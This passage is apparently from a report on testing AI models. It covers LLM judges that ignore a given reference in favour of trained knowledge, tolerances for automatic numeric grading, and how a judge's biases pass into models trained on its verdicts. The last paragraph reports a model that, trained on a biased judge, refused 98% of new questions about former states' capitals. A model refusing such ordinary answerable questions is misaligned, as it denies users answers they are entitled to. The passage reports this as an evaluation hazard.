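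**An automatic judge may grade from what it learned in training instead of the reference it is given.** Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, had 13 models grade answers against a reference, then replaced the reference with a false one and instructed the models to follow it. On science questions with randomly chosen replacements, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, while GPT-5's fell only from 97.6% to 95.3%. Judges often rejected answers that matched the reference they were given. In a test of old figures, a judge that has learned a superseded value could mark the correct new one wrong, and invented quantities might also cause grading errors.

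A simple program can grade answers to most questions by extracting the number and unit and comparing them with the reference. The tolerance must be smaller than half the gap between the competing figures. For uranium that gap is 0.9%, so accepting anything within 1% would count both answers as right. A person or a model still has to judge whether an answer describes a dispute fairly. Cattan's team used Gemini 2.5 Flash for this, which was also one of the models tested. Its judgments of how answers handled conflicts agreed with people's in 89 of 100 cases.

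A judge's mistakes matter even more if developers later train a model on its verdicts. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) found in 814 training runs that models pick up a judge's bias about a whole kind of question. One judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states, and the model trained on its verdicts refused to answer 98% of new questions of that kind. Overall accuracy didn't reveal the loss. A judge that wrongly rejected most revised half-lives could do similar damage, so testers need to check its error rate separately for valid and superseded figures.
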